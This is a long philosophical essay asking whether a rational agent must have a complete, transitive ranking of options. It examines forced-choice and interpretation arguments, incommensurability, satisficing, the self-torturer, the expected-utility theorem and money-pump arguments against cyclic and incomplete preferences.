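*How Not to be Stupid*, a series of posts on the rationality forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who can choose already has a ranking. Its author, who writes as Psy-Kosh, takes preferring A to B to mean that you would give up B to get A. Suppose you claim that you don't prefer either one but don't value them equally either, and you are then forced to choose. You can take A, take B, or let something else decide, such as a coin. On Psy-Kosh's account, if you would take A, you already rank it higher, and if you would leave it to the coin, you are indifferent, or close enough to it that you care more about not having to make the choice yourself.

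Psy-Kosh calls this the weakest point in the series. The post originally argued instead that a person who cannot compare some outcomes will defeat her own purposes through a series of exchanges. A reader of *How Not to be Stupid* replied that someone might exchange ten dollars for horrible torture if she knew she could immediately exchange the torture for twenty dollars. She would end up with twenty dollars and no torture, and nobody would conclude that she prefers torture to ten dollars. In April 2009 Psy-Kosh withdrew the claim to have ruled out incomparable outcomes.

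The argument from forced choice has a problem too, because treating every choice as a ranking can create the inconsistency that the series' author wants to rule out. The chooser described earlier has a rule that leaves job A, with its higher pay, unranked against job B, with its longer leave. Suppose she takes B over A-plus, which is A with an extra thousand a year, and on another occasion takes A over B-plus, which is B with an extra thousand. If each choice expresses a preference, she prefers B to A-plus and A to B-plus. She also prefers A-plus to A and B-plus to B, because each pays more for the same leave. Her preferences then form a circle, with B over A-plus, A-plus over A, A over B-plus, and B-plus over B. But if she simply took one of two jobs that she had not ranked, she has followed her rule and has no circular preferences.

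Another reader objected that someone who prefers Italian food may choose a Mexican restaurant because her friends want to go there. The usual answer is that she ranks an Italian meal with her friends first, a Mexican meal with them second, and an Italian meal alone last. Psy-Kosh accepts this and explains that the ranking was always meant to cover total states of the world. This preserves the link between choice and preference, but as one commenter pointed out, all our actual preferences concern incomplete states, because we know little and our minds are limited. The encyclopedia entry similarly says that nobody can deliberate about anything as large as a completely specified possible world. If only total states can be ranked properly, no human has the kind of ranking the argument needs.

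Psy-Kosh dismisses circular preferences as "not really what I'd call preferences" because they would keep someone switching from one option to the next. A related argument in the Stanford entry is that preferences should guide choice, and circular ones cannot do this when all the options are available at once, because whichever box of ornaments the woman takes, she prefers another. Critics reply that some preferences never guide a choice. A person with a lottery ticket prefers winning to losing, although she cannot choose between them. Indifference does not tell us which option to take either, and nobody considers it irrational for that. Circular preferences can also guide someone when she has only two of the boxes to choose from.

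The argument from choice therefore supports at most the momentary version, and only if taking an option is always evidence of preferring it or being indifferent. Defining preferences by choices would guarantee this, but Watzl's objection to such definitions would apply.

### Whether an agent's attitudes could make sense without one

Davidson and David Lewis offer a deeper argument, based on what it takes to have beliefs and desires at all. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), Lewis imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how his body has moved and would move, but nothing about his mind. He asks which facts would make it true that Karl wants one thing and believes another. He answers that Karl's attitudes are whatever states best fit our common-sense theory of persons, an important part of which is that people have good reasons for what they do. If Karl's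 arm goes up, we should ascribe beliefs and desires to him that make raising it a good idea.

Lewis states this more precisely in terms of expected utility, which is the value to the agent of an action's possible results, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. Of the things Karl could do at a given time, the one he does should have the highest expected utility, or tie for it. This requires his attitudes to be, in Lewis's words, "coherent enough to permit the comparison" of the alternatives. If Karl's movements fit no such set of attitudes, we would have no basis for saying that he wanted anything, and he would not be an agent in the standard sense. This is an argument for the constitutive reading of the ranking claim.

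Davidson applied the same approach to transitivity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, he denied that there is an underlying mental reality we could study apart from the standards we use to interpret people, which are partly standards of rationality. He therefore compared "prefer" with "longer than". If someone reported that one stick was longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would doubt that he was using "longer" with its usual meaning. Davidson thought we should interpret "preferred to" in the same way.

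But the comparison with length is imperfect. We can't say what it would be for three sticks to form such a circle, whereas we can say exactly why the woman with the ornaments prefers each box to the next, and predict which one she will take from any pair. If these connections to reasons and choices are not enough to make her attitudes preferences, Davidson needs to explain what is missing.

Lewis's version is less strict, requiring only that a person's attitudes conform to the theory "for the most part, more or less". He mentions a compulsive thief whose desires are confused. No account of what the thief wants fits everything he does, and several compromise accounts may fit equally well. Lewis takes this to show that the thief's desires are really indeterminate, not that he has none. He also allows desires to change with time. If Karl chooses A over B on Monday, B over C on Tuesday and C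 over A on Wednesday, we can suppose that he changed his mind, in which case his preferences were never circular at any one time.

In a 1983 postscript to *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis further loosened the connection between an individual's behaviour and his attitudes. He wrote that he had put the problem in an unduly individualistic way, by asking about Karl as if he were the only being of his kind. If a state is a desire partly because of the role it plays in other human beings, then Karl could have desires even if they were unusually disordered.

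A defender might try to get a stronger result from representation theorems, which prove that if someone's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can describe her as maximising expected utility, with definite degrees of belief and desire. Lewis and Davidson both relied on such a theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) argue that no existing theorem can do what Lewis and Davidson wanted. They are arguing against the view that physical facts fix mental ones, but their argument also matters here. Ordinary, imperfect people have to satisfy any theory of what having attitudes consists in. Otherwise the theory wrongly implies that they have no beliefs or desires.

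Jeffrey's axioms are relatively weak, but they leave too much open. Suppose Karla wants a successful career and considers two possibilities: that she has one and it snows in London next December, and that she has one and it snows in Copenhagen. She may well think the second is more likely. But even if we knew all her preferences between propositions, we could not tell which she thinks is more likely, because in Jeffrey's theory preferences fix only the product of probability and utility.

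Leonard Savage's 1954 theory does determine a unique set of probabilities, but it requires preferences about far more. Savage assumes that for each possible result, there is an act that would produce it whatever happened. A later theory needs only two such acts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that even then, Karla would need a preference about an act that had the same result whether a meteorite killed all of humanity or humanity survived for another 200,000 years. No such act is possible, and she may have no attitude towards it.

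So the interpretation argument supports a version between the momentary and no-cycles ones. We could not ascribe desires to a creature whose choices fitted no pattern, and a creature whose preferences were cyclic throughout might be as hard to understand. But we can understand someone with a few cycles or many gaps in her preferences. Jeffrey's axioms include completeness, so an interpreter who required people to satisfy them fully would have to conclude that anyone with a gap in her preferences has no attitudes, and therefore that most people are not agents.

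### Choosing between equals

In the example known as Buridan's ass, a hungry ass stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. The example is named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, although it does not appear in his surviving works. The ass's behaviour is meant to be absurd. A person in the same position would take one of the bales, as shoppers do when they take one of many identical tins from a shelf. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this picking, as opposed to choosing for a reason.

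Picking is consistent with all three versions of the ranking claim, because they allow ties. The ass ranks either bale above starvation and is indifferent between the two. But the ranking does not explain why it eats the left bale and not the right one. The explanation must be something else, perhaps a habit of turning left or a random event in its brain. If an agent can act when her ranking leaves two options tied, it is hard to see why she could not also act when she has not ranked them at all.

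A defender might answer that an indifferent chooser at least has permission to pick, because she knows she will lose nothing by taking either bale. Someone with a gap in her preferences doesn't know this. But she does know that she doesn't prefer the alternative, and this may be all the permission she needs. The chooser who takes job B can say that A was not better by her rule, just as the shopper can say the next tin was not better.

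### Careers, composers and sculptors

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people constantly choose between options that reason does not rank. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he discusses someone who could become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Both careers may be worthwhile, and neither better than the other. If they were equally good, a small increase in lawyers' pay would make law the better choice, but such an increase does not show that the clarinettist should have studied law. Raz calls such options incommensurable.

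Raz thinks the person can still act for a reason. On his view, reasons usually make an option eligible without requiring us to take it. The interest of legal work is a reason to become a lawyer, and the pleasure of making music is a reason to become a clarinettist. Someone who becomes a clarinettist acts for the sake of the music, and can explain her choice without claiming that music is better than law. She cannot give a reason for choosing music over law, just as the shopper cannot say why she took one tin rather than another, but both acted intentionally.

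If Raz is right about the person's state of mind as well as the value of the careers, the momentary version is false, because she can become a clarinettist without preferring it to becoming a lawyer or being indifferent between the two. A defender of the momentary version might say that she must have preferred music by the time she signed the contract. Perhaps she did, but she might have formed this preference because she had decided, in which case it could not explain the decision.

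A defender of the ranking claim could also weaken it considerably, and say only that someone choosing between law and music must prefer the career she takes to something, even if just to having no career. But a preference for music over nothing may just be her desire for music. Weakening the ranking claim this way would reduce it to the attitude claim, and it would not explain how she resolved the conflict between law and music.

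In "The Possibility of Parity" (2002), Ruth Chang argues that two options can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. She considers Mozart and Michelangelo as creative artists. Neither seems better, and a slightly better Mozart would not clearly surpass Michelangelo, so they do not seem equal. Chang then introduces Talentlessi, a really bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly better than Talentlessi, so we can compare a composer with a sculptor. She next imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. Chang argues that one such small improvement cannot make a comparable pair incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since he is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo, nor equal to him, Chang concludes that there is a fourth relation, which she calls being on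 a par.

The argument relies on many small steps, as the example of the thousand cups of coffee does, so we should be wary of assuming that no single step makes a difference. John Broome and others argue that in such cases it is vague whether one option is better, and that we need no fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. On that view, Mozart might be neither clearly better than Michelangelo nor clearly not better.

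Which of them is right matters less for the ranking claim. Completeness, in decision theory, requires a person to prefer one option, prefer the other or be indifferent between them, and a person who regards two careers as on a par does none of these. She has compared the careers, but the comparison does not settle which to take. Chang has suggested that in such a case we can commit ourselves to one option and thereby give ourselves a new reason for it. The person would then have a ranking that she made by choosing, whereas *How Not to be Stupid* assumes that the ranking existed before the choice.

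### Taking the first option that is good enough

Raz's chooser considers two careers together without ranking them, whereas the economist Herbert Simon described people who never consider all their alternatives together. In "A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice" (1955), he argued that people lack the information and the ability to calculate that they would need to find the best option, and often look for one that is good enough. He later called this satisficing. For example, someone selling a house might set a price she would accept and take the first offer that reaches it.

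Looking for a flat involves more of a conflict, because cheap flats tend to be far from work. Suppose a tenant decides to accept any two-bedroom flat that costs less than 1,200 a month and is within forty minutes of her office. She rejects four flats and takes the fifth. She has traded rent against distance, since she pays more and travels further than she would have liked. But she compared the first four flats only with her requirements, and she never saw a sixth.

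We could say that she has a ranking with two levels, acceptable flats above unacceptable ones, and is indifferent within each level. But she doesn't seem to be indifferent between acceptable flats, since she might well have preferred the sunnier of two if an agent had shown her both on the same day. Or we could say that she compared taking the fifth flat with continuing to look. She might have, but to work out the value of continuing, she would have needed to estimate what flats were still to come and how much time, effort and money further searching would take. Simon's point was that people often cannot do this and act anyway.

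A defender of rankings may suspect that her requirements came from a hidden comparison. Perhaps she set the limit at forty minutes because she would rather pay more than travel longer. But she might equally have copied it from a friend, or raised it after a week without success. The method works the same wherever the limits come from. It requires a judgement that some things are acceptable and others are not, which is a more modest attitude than a ranking of flats.

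### The self-torturer

The circle of ornaments is harmless, because the woman would be happy with any of the boxes. Warren Quinn, who also devised the example of the man who turns on radios, described a harmful circle. A man wears an implanted medical device with 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each setting causes very slightly more pain than the one before. Every week he may stay where he is or advance by one setting. He gets $10,000 for each advance, but he can never go back. Each time, he prefers to advance, because the extra pain seems negligible compared with the money. If he always advances, he will end up with $10 million and in such agony that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0.

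His preferences run in a circle, from 0 through every higher setting and back to 0. But he is plainly an agent. Each week he turns the dial to get 10,000 dollars, and we can explain what he does in the ordinary way, by his desire for the money and his belief that turning the dial will bring it. If a person could have these preferences, the no-cycles version is wrong about what every agent must be like. One might reply that he could not have them, because the pain must make some single step not worth taking. Someone who says this should still admit that he could believe every step was worth taking and act on that belief.

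In *Choosing Well* (2023), Chrisoula Andreou accepts that the man's preferences may be rational and asks how he could avoid the disaster. According to Thoma, Andreou distinguishes two kinds of response to an option. A preference is a relational response, which compares the option with another, while a categorial response puts it in a class such as "great", "good" or "terrible". The man prefers setting 501 to setting 500, but he can also see that life at a low setting with plenty of money would be good and that life at 1,000 would be terrible.

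Applying these categories to one step at a time will not stop him, because their boundaries are vague and no single advance takes him from a clearly good setting to one that is clearly not. Andreou therefore applies them to the whole series of choices. She holds that, barring surprises, an agent should not make a series of choices that leaves her in a worse category than she could have reached. To comply, the man must at some point refuse an advance he would prefer to make. Many decision theorists reject requirements of this kind because they think rationality concerns only a person's attitudes at a given moment.

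Thoma accepts that we may have to judge a whole series of choices but doubts that the man needs categories. She suggests he could use a rule that Nicholas Miller developed in 1980 for voting theory. Option A covers option B if he prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything he prefers B to. The rule forbids him to end up with a covered option.

In a simplified version of the case, he prefers the higher of two settings when they are at most 100 apart and the lower one when they are further apart. He therefore prefers 1,000 only to the hundred settings just below it. He prefers 0 to all of those and to 1,000, so 0 covers 1,000. Setting 0 likewise covers every other setting above 200, and nothing covers any setting from 0 to 200. The rule uses only his circular preferences, and under it he should stop by 200.

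Thoma thinks that neither preferences nor categories are fundamental, since the man forms both from what he thinks of money and pain. He could also get either of them wrong. She and Andreou agree that he can choose sensibly without straightening out his preferences, but disagree about how many comparisons he needs. Thoma's rule requires preferences between many pairs of settings. Andreou's proposal requires very few, but the man does have to regard "good" as better than "terrible".

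Suppose that he follows Andreou and stops at setting 150. He stops intentionally, for the sake of a tolerable life, but he still prefers setting 151. The momentary version does not allow for this, because it requires him to prefer the option he takes or be indifferent. A defender can reply that his real choice was between a good life and an agonising one, and that he preferred the good life. But the defender is then explaining his action by a much coarser ranking of the lives his choices could lead to, and no longer by his preference between the two settings.

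## What theorems about choice show

The self-torturer can stop at a tolerable setting only by refusing an advance that he would prefer to make. Most people choosing between a few options do not have this problem, because they can find one to which they prefer none of the others. Theorems about choice state the conditions that someone's preferences must meet for such an option always to exist, and the further conditions they must meet for numbers to represent them.

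### When there is always an acceptable option

An option is acceptable if the agent prefers nothing else on offer to it. The woman choosing between boxes of ornaments has no acceptable box, because her preferences are circular and for each box there is another that she prefers. Every selection from a finite set of options contains an acceptable one if and only if the agent's preferences have no cycles.

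To prove this, suppose first that there are no cycles. We start with any option on offer and, whenever the agent prefers another available option to the current one, move to that option. We can never return to an option we have left, because the moves in between would form a cycle. Since there are only finitely many options, the moves must end, and the option where they end is acceptable. Now suppose that there is a cycle, and that the agent can choose only from the options in it. For each option, there is another that she prefers to it, so none is acceptable.

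The proof would fail for an infinite set. If someone always prefers more money and can have any sum she names, her preferences contain no cycles, but no sum is acceptable because she would always prefer a larger one.

The proof does not assume complete preferences, so an agent who is content with an acceptable option does not need them. The chooser with the three job offers prefers A-plus to A and does not rank B against either, so A-plus and B are both acceptable and A is not. She would be unable to choose only if she insisted on an offer at least as good as every other, because none of the three is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a rule of always taking the best option in this sense works only if preferences are complete as well as free of cycles.

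Her gap does affect which options are acceptable. If she could choose only between A and B, both would be acceptable. Adding A-plus rules out A but leaves B. If her preferences were complete and transitive, A and B would be tied, so the extra thousand would make A-plus better than both and rule out B too. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) examine arguments that use a slight improvement like this one to reveal a gap. They conclude that such arguments need not reveal any problem for the possibility of rational choice, and that if there is a problem, it arguably arises for complete preferences. One possible reason is that, in the job example, she would violate transitivity only if her gaps were ties.

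The theorem implies only that an agent with circular preferences cannot always choose an acceptable option. She might still choose by another rule. A rule that Thomas Schwartz proposed in 1972 would let the woman take any of the three boxes of ornaments.

### The expected-utility theorem

So far the options have been certain outcomes, but people usually have to choose between gambles. If Nora leaves her tea and runs for the train, she may still miss it. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Its axioms are:

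- Completeness and transitivity: the agent's preferences between lotteries have no gaps and are transitive.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, provided that she would otherwise get the same thing in both cases.
- Continuity: if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then she prefers some mixture of X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other mixture of them.

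According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can assign a number u(o), called a utility, to each outcome o so that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. Writing p(o) for the probability of o in lottery X and q(o) for its probability in lottery Y, this means that

X ≽ Y if and only if Σ p(o)u(o) ≥ Σ q(o)u(o).

The numbers are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit, as with scales of temperature.

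We can derive Nora's utilities from her preferences. Suppose her favourite outcome is catching the train and her least favourite is getting neither the train nor the tea. We assign these utilities of 1 and 0. The utility of tea is then the chance of catching the train that she would consider as good as having tea for certain. If that chance is 40 per cent, tea has a utility of 0.4. If her actual chance of catching the train is 50 per cent, running for it has an expected utility of 0.5, more than tea's 0.4, so she runs.

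This procedure assumes that Nora either ranks every such gamble against the tea or is indifferent. Suppose instead that she prefers the tea when her chance of catching the train is below 30 per cent, prefers to run when it is above 60 per cent, and in between neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Then no single number can be assigned to the tea. The theorem can't supply one, because it assumes that her preferences are complete.

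There is also a direct reason why nobody with a gap in their preferences can have a utility function of this kind. Bales, Cohen and Handfield point out in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that, given any two real numbers, either one is greater or they are equal. So if numbers represent all of someone's preferences, those preferences must be complete.

We can still use numbers to represent preferences that have gaps. We give a higher number to any option that the agent prefers to another, but we do not infer a preference whenever one number is higher. Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that, under fairly wide conditions, the set of all utility functions that fit an agent in this one-way sense determines her preferences. We can score each job offer, for example, by adding its pay to the value of its leave at some price per day.

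| Offer | Score at 300 a day | Score at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36,000 | 40,000 |
| A-plus | 37,000 | 41,000 |
| B | 34,500 | 41,500 |

The chooser prefers one offer to another exactly when the first scores higher at every positive price. A-plus scores higher than A at every such price, so she prefers it to A. B scores lowest of the three at a price of 300 and highest at 500, so she does not rank it against either of the others. The scores at all positive prices together describe her preferences exactly, although the scores at any single price do not.

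Bales and colleagues also argue that rationality cannot require completeness. There are infinitely many possible outcomes, but people can hold only a finite number of things in mind and carry out only finitely many calculations. If rationality can require only what people are able to do, it cannot require coherent preferences about everything. A defender of completeness could reply that the theory describes an ideal that people may approach without reaching, but would still be conceding that actual agents manage without complete preferences.

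Even when someone's preferences satisfy all the axioms, her utility function need not correspond to anything in her mind. Suppose a clerk decides which gambles to accept by looking them up in a printed table. If the entries happen to satisfy the axioms, we can describe him as maximising expected utility, though he calculates nothing and may not care how the gambles turn out. Different formulas can also produce the same ranking. If we choose the zero so that all the utilities are positive, for example, ranking lotteries by the square of their expected utility gives the same order. We therefore cannot infer from the theorem which calculation an agent performs, or whether she performs one at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about machines, plants and institutions. Their behaviour may fit a preference ordering, and we can reconstruct preferences from it without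 claiming that they have any.

### Testing purchases for consistency

Economists often infer preferences from what people buy. If a shopper could have afforded a different bundle of goods and still had money left over, economists conclude that she prefers the bundle she bought. This is called a revealed preference, and the inference assumes that she prefers more of a good to less.

Suppose a shopper buys rice and beans, and write (2,4) for 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. On Monday rice costs 1 a kilo and beans cost 2, and she buys (2,4). On Tuesday rice costs 2 and beans cost 1, and she buys (4,2).

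| Day | Prices of rice and beans | Cost of (2,4) | Cost of (4,2) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1,2) | 10 | 8 | (2,4) |
| Tuesday | (2,1) | 8 | 10 | (4,2) |

On Monday a shopper bought the bundle (2,4) for 10 when she could have bought (4,2) for 8, which suggests she prefers (2,4). On Tuesday she bought (4,2) for 10 when she could have bought (2,4) for 8, which suggests the opposite. No single ranking on which more is better could produce both choices.

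The economist Sydney Afriat proposed an index of how serious such conflicts are. We allow that the shopper may have wasted some of her money, and infer a preference only if the bundle she rejected cost less than a certain fraction of what she spent. At a fraction of 0.9, the limit is 9. Each rejected bundle cost 8, so we still infer both preferences, and they conflict. At 0.8, the limit is 8, so we infer neither preference and the conflict disappears. Her index is 0.8, the highest fraction at which her purchases are consistent. A shopper whose purchases never conflict has an index of 1.

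A shopper can have an index below 1 without having circular preferences, because she may not rank some bundles against each other. Suppose she prefers one bundle to another exactly when it has at least as much of both goods and more of one. Then (2,4) was an acceptable choice on Monday and (4,2) on Tuesday, because on each day she couldn't have bought more of either good without giving up some of the other. These choices fail the test even though her preferences contain no cycles.

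She still ends up with 6 kilos of each good, when for the same money she could have had 7.5 kilos of each by buying (5,2.5) on Monday and (2.5,5) on Tuesday. Even someone who ranks one bundle above another only when it contains more can make two acceptable choices that add up to a worse result than another she could have had.

People can also fail a test of this kind for good reasons. The encyclopedia describes a visitor who stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home, but leaves when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The visitor has reversed the choice between tea and going home, but isn't confused, because the offer of cocaine revealed something about the friend.

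Passing the test may show very little. Suppose a shopper spends 10 on one trip and 20 on the next, at the same prices. Whatever she bought on the second trip was too expensive for the first, so her purchases pass the test even if she picked them at random. The method also treats every choice as expressing a ranking, as Psy-Kosh's argument from forced choice does, so it cannot provide evidence that she had a complete ranking before she chose.

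### Charging someone for going in a circle

The shopper's loss and the supposed irrationality of cycles have led philosophers to ask what an exploiter could do to someone with disordered preferences. Suppose that a woman prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 for any swap to something she prefers. She starts with A and pays 1 each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A. After these three trades she has A again but is poorer by 3, and the exploiter can repeat the sequence.

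Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adds the condition that the woman must know from the beginning which offers she will get. Otherwise she may lose because the exploiter knows more than she does, which would not show that anything is wrong with her preferences.

If she does know, she can escape by working backwards from the last trade. She would accept the swap from B to A, so swapping C for B would leave her with A and poorer by 3. She would rather keep C and be poorer by only 1, so she makes the first trade and refuses the second. She has paid for something she prefers to A, and nobody has exploited her.

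Gustafsson replies with a different series of offers, in which foresight itself leads her to lose money. She holds A, and each offer she accepts ends the series:

1. She may pay 1 and keep A.
2. If she refuses, she may swap A for B at no charge.
3. If she refuses that too, she may swap A for C at no charge.

At the last offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. Refusing B at the middle offer would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. Refusing to pay at the start would then leave her with B, so she pays if she prefers A to B by more than 1. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept A without paying. In another version of the series, the same reasoning costs her more than a million dollars.

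Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable given what she prefers. He objects to her preferences, because they prevent her from carrying out the simple plan of refusing every offer. His argument relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, under which whether it is rational to take an option depends only on what can still happen from that point on. If she stuck to that plan, she would keep her money, but at the last offer she would have to turn down C, which she prefers to A, because of an earlier decision.

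Even if the argument succeeds, it supports a weaker condition than transitivity. Mongin points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (2012) that the classic version covers only cycles of strict preference. It does not apply to someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but prefers A to C, as a person might be with three cups of coffee. Gustafsson tried in 2010 to extend the argument to such cases, using lotteries over the three options.

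### Losing money through a gap

The chooser with the job offers has no cyclic preferences, but she can also end up worse off. Suppose she holds A-plus and someone offers her B in exchange. She does not prefer A-plus to B, so she has no objection to swapping. Someone then offers her A for B, and she has no objection to that either. After both swaps she has A, which is A-plus without the extra thousand a year.

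Bales and colleagues describe a similar loop that can go on indefinitely. An agent prefers B-plus to B but does not rank A against either. He swaps A for B, pays ten cents to exchange B for B-plus, and swaps B-plus for A. He then has A again and ten cents less.

The woman who pays to go in a circle prefers each new item to the one she gives up, so her preferences lead her to trade. The job chooser's preferences only allow her loss, since she could have kept A-plus without acting against any of them. An opponent of gaps therefore has to argue that preferences are irrational if they even permit such a loss. Gustafsson accepts a conclusion of this sort, and claims that there are compelling money-pump arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, though only something close to one for continuity.

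Whether she has done anything wrong may depend on why she has no ranking. Gustafsson's earlier paper *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) distinguishes two interpretations of someone who cannot rank a career in law against one as a clarinettist. Her preferences may be incomplete, or it may be indeterminate what she prefers. Suppose the job chooser puts some price on a day of leave, but it is indeterminate which. Swapping A-plus for B makes sense only if a day is worth at least 467 to her, and swapping B for A only if it is worth at most 400. No price justifies both swaps, so she can know that making both would be a mistake, even though it is indeterminate which swap would be mistaken. If she has no price at all, she cannot reason this way and needs some other way to avoid the loss.

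She can avoid this by never taking anything she considers worse than an option she has already turned down. She turned down A-plus when she took B, and she considers A worse than A-plus, so under this rule she keeps B rather than swapping it for A. The rule also stops the loop that costs ten cents a time, because after paying, the agent could get back only A less ten cents, which is worse than the A he gave up at the start.

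She can always follow the rule if she can always keep what she has. Suppose that what she holds is no worse than anything she has turned down, and someone offers her a new item. She can take the new item if she prefers it to the old one, and keep the old one otherwise. Either way, what she holds is still no worse than anything she has turned down. If she takes the new item, anything better than it would, by transitivity, also be better than the old one, and she has turned down nothing better than the old one.

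Sometimes she cannot keep what she has. If giving up A-plus would leave her with only A and an even worse job to choose from, the rule comes too late to help. She then has to consider the whole series of choices in advance. She can compare the results of all the plans open to her, pick one with an acceptable result, and carry it out. The no-cycles theorem guarantees that such a plan exists if the number of plans is finite. Sami Petersen proposed a rule for choosing among plans in 2023. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* cites that work and others on series of choices.

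### Whether a rule about the past is legitimate

The philosopher Elliott Thornley relies on rules like this one to reject the money pump for completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems*, he objects to a common claim in discussions of artificial intelligence, that mathematicians have proved that any agent who does not maximise expected utility will lose out. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage do not prove this, because they cover only agents who satisfy their axioms. To argue that agents ought to satisfy the axioms, or that advanced ones will, people use money-pump arguments, which are not theorems and need substantive assumptions. Thornley argues that one crucial assumption is probably false, because an agent can decline any option worse than one it has already refused.

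Such an agent violates Decision-Tree Separability. Suppose two people have the same preferences as the job chooser and both hold B. One gave up A-plus to get it, and the other has never had another offer. If each is now offered A, the rule requires the first to refuse but allows the second to accept, though they want the same things and have the same future options. Gustafsson considers this a mistake because he thinks an option that is no longer available is irrelevant to what it is rational to do now. He also thinks that agents who try to avoid exploitation by sticking to plans face problems of their own.

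By contrast, the essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* treats this disregard of the past as an assumption that needs defending. People often let earlier choices guide later ones. Someone who has decided to spend the evening cooking doesn't reconsider every time she passes a restaurant. If she did, she would seldom carry out such plans. Bales and colleagues mention that an agent with gaps in its preferences might escape the pump by committing to plans or by taking past decisions into account, but they leave open whether either works.

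Looking back excuses circular preferences less well than it excuses gaps. The woman who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could also refuse anything worse than an option she has turned down. But after swapping A for C, she would have to refuse B because she prefers A to B, even though she prefers B to C, which she now holds. The job chooser's rule never requires her to act against a preference. When it forbids her to swap B for A, she has no preference for A over B. This is a good reason to treat gaps more leniently than cycles.

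Another objection is that the rule completes her preferences in practice. Once she has traded A-plus for B, she will always refuse to trade B for A, as would someone who preferred B to A. On this view, her preferences started with a gap that her first choice closed, and an observer who saw only her choices could describe her with an ordinary ranking.

That is true of some series of choices but not of all. Suppose she holds A-plus, swaps it for B, and swaps back. Then someone offers her B-plus, which is B with an extra thousand a year. She takes it, and again swaps back to A-plus. She has never taken anything worse than an option she turned down, so she has followed the rule. An observer who assumed that she had a complete ranking would conclude that she considered A-plus exactly as good as both B and B-plus. By transitivity, B and B-plus would then be equally good. But she prefers B-plus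 to B, and would take it whenever she had the choice, so no complete and transitive ranking fits her behaviour.

The rule excludes only options that are worse than something she has refused. It never determines which of two acceptable options she should choose, so those gaps in her preferences remain however long she keeps trading.

### Missing out on gains

An agent who never suffers a certain loss may still miss a certain gain, like the shopper who went home with 6 kilos of each good instead of 7.5. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell base an argument against incomplete preferences on such gains. They imagine sharing a pizza and accepting a different topping only if both prefer it. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. As a pair they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they do not rank anchovy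 against either, because one of them would object to any switch to or from anchovy.

John vetoes any swap from mushroom pizza to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. So if they start with mushroom, they may stay with it, even though both prefer pepperoni and could get it in two swaps. Wentworth and Lorell propose a contract in which each gives up his veto. The pair then ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

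Depending on which offers are common, this could leave them with anchovy more or less often than before, and one of them might be worse off. The contract therefore uses chance to decide whether each man gives up his veto. They set the two probabilities so that they expect to get anchovy as often as they would without the contract. The only overall effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps of this kind have an incentive to close them.

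The argument depends on the assumption that someone with a gap in her preferences between two options will refuse to trade one for the other. If the job chooser held A and refused every swap that she did not positively prefer, she would turn down B and miss a later chance to exchange it for A-plus. But she has no objection to taking B. If she knows that both offers are coming, she can plan to accept them both without ranking B against A or A-plus, because she prefers ending up with A-plus to keeping A.

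This is harder if she doesn't know which offers will come. She might then do well to adopt a policy of accepting B for A and A-plus for B, which would amount to ranking B between the two. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge weaknesses in their case. Their agents ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract, and two people who expected different offers might not find terms that suited both. The contract also has no bearing on whether an agent needs a complete ranking to act, because the pair can negotiate and sign it while their joint preferences are still incomplete.

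### Gaps and uncertainty

Uncertainty raises a problem for gaps in preference even when there is only one choice to make. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two envelopes contains job A and which contains job B. Whichever job is in the left envelope pays an extra thousand a year, and the chooser may take either envelope.

| Coin | Left envelope | Right envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A-plus | B |
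| Tails | B-plus | A |

If the coin landed heads, she does not prefer A-plus to B. If it landed tails, she does not prefer B-plus to A. So in either case, the right envelope's contents are no worse than the left's. Bales and colleagues defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an action if its result is no worse than those of the alternatives in every possible state of the world, provided that the agent's choice does not affect which state is actual. This principle permits her to take the right envelope.

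But the left envelope gives her an even chance of A-plus or B-plus, and the right one an even chance of plain A or plain B. Whatever price we put on a day of leave, the left envelope is worth a thousand more on average. On Caspar Hare's theory, prospectism, what an agent may do depends on the possible ways of completing her preferences. All of them favour the left envelope, so on this theory she should take it. Bales and colleagues keep Competitiveness and reject prospectism because the two conflict.

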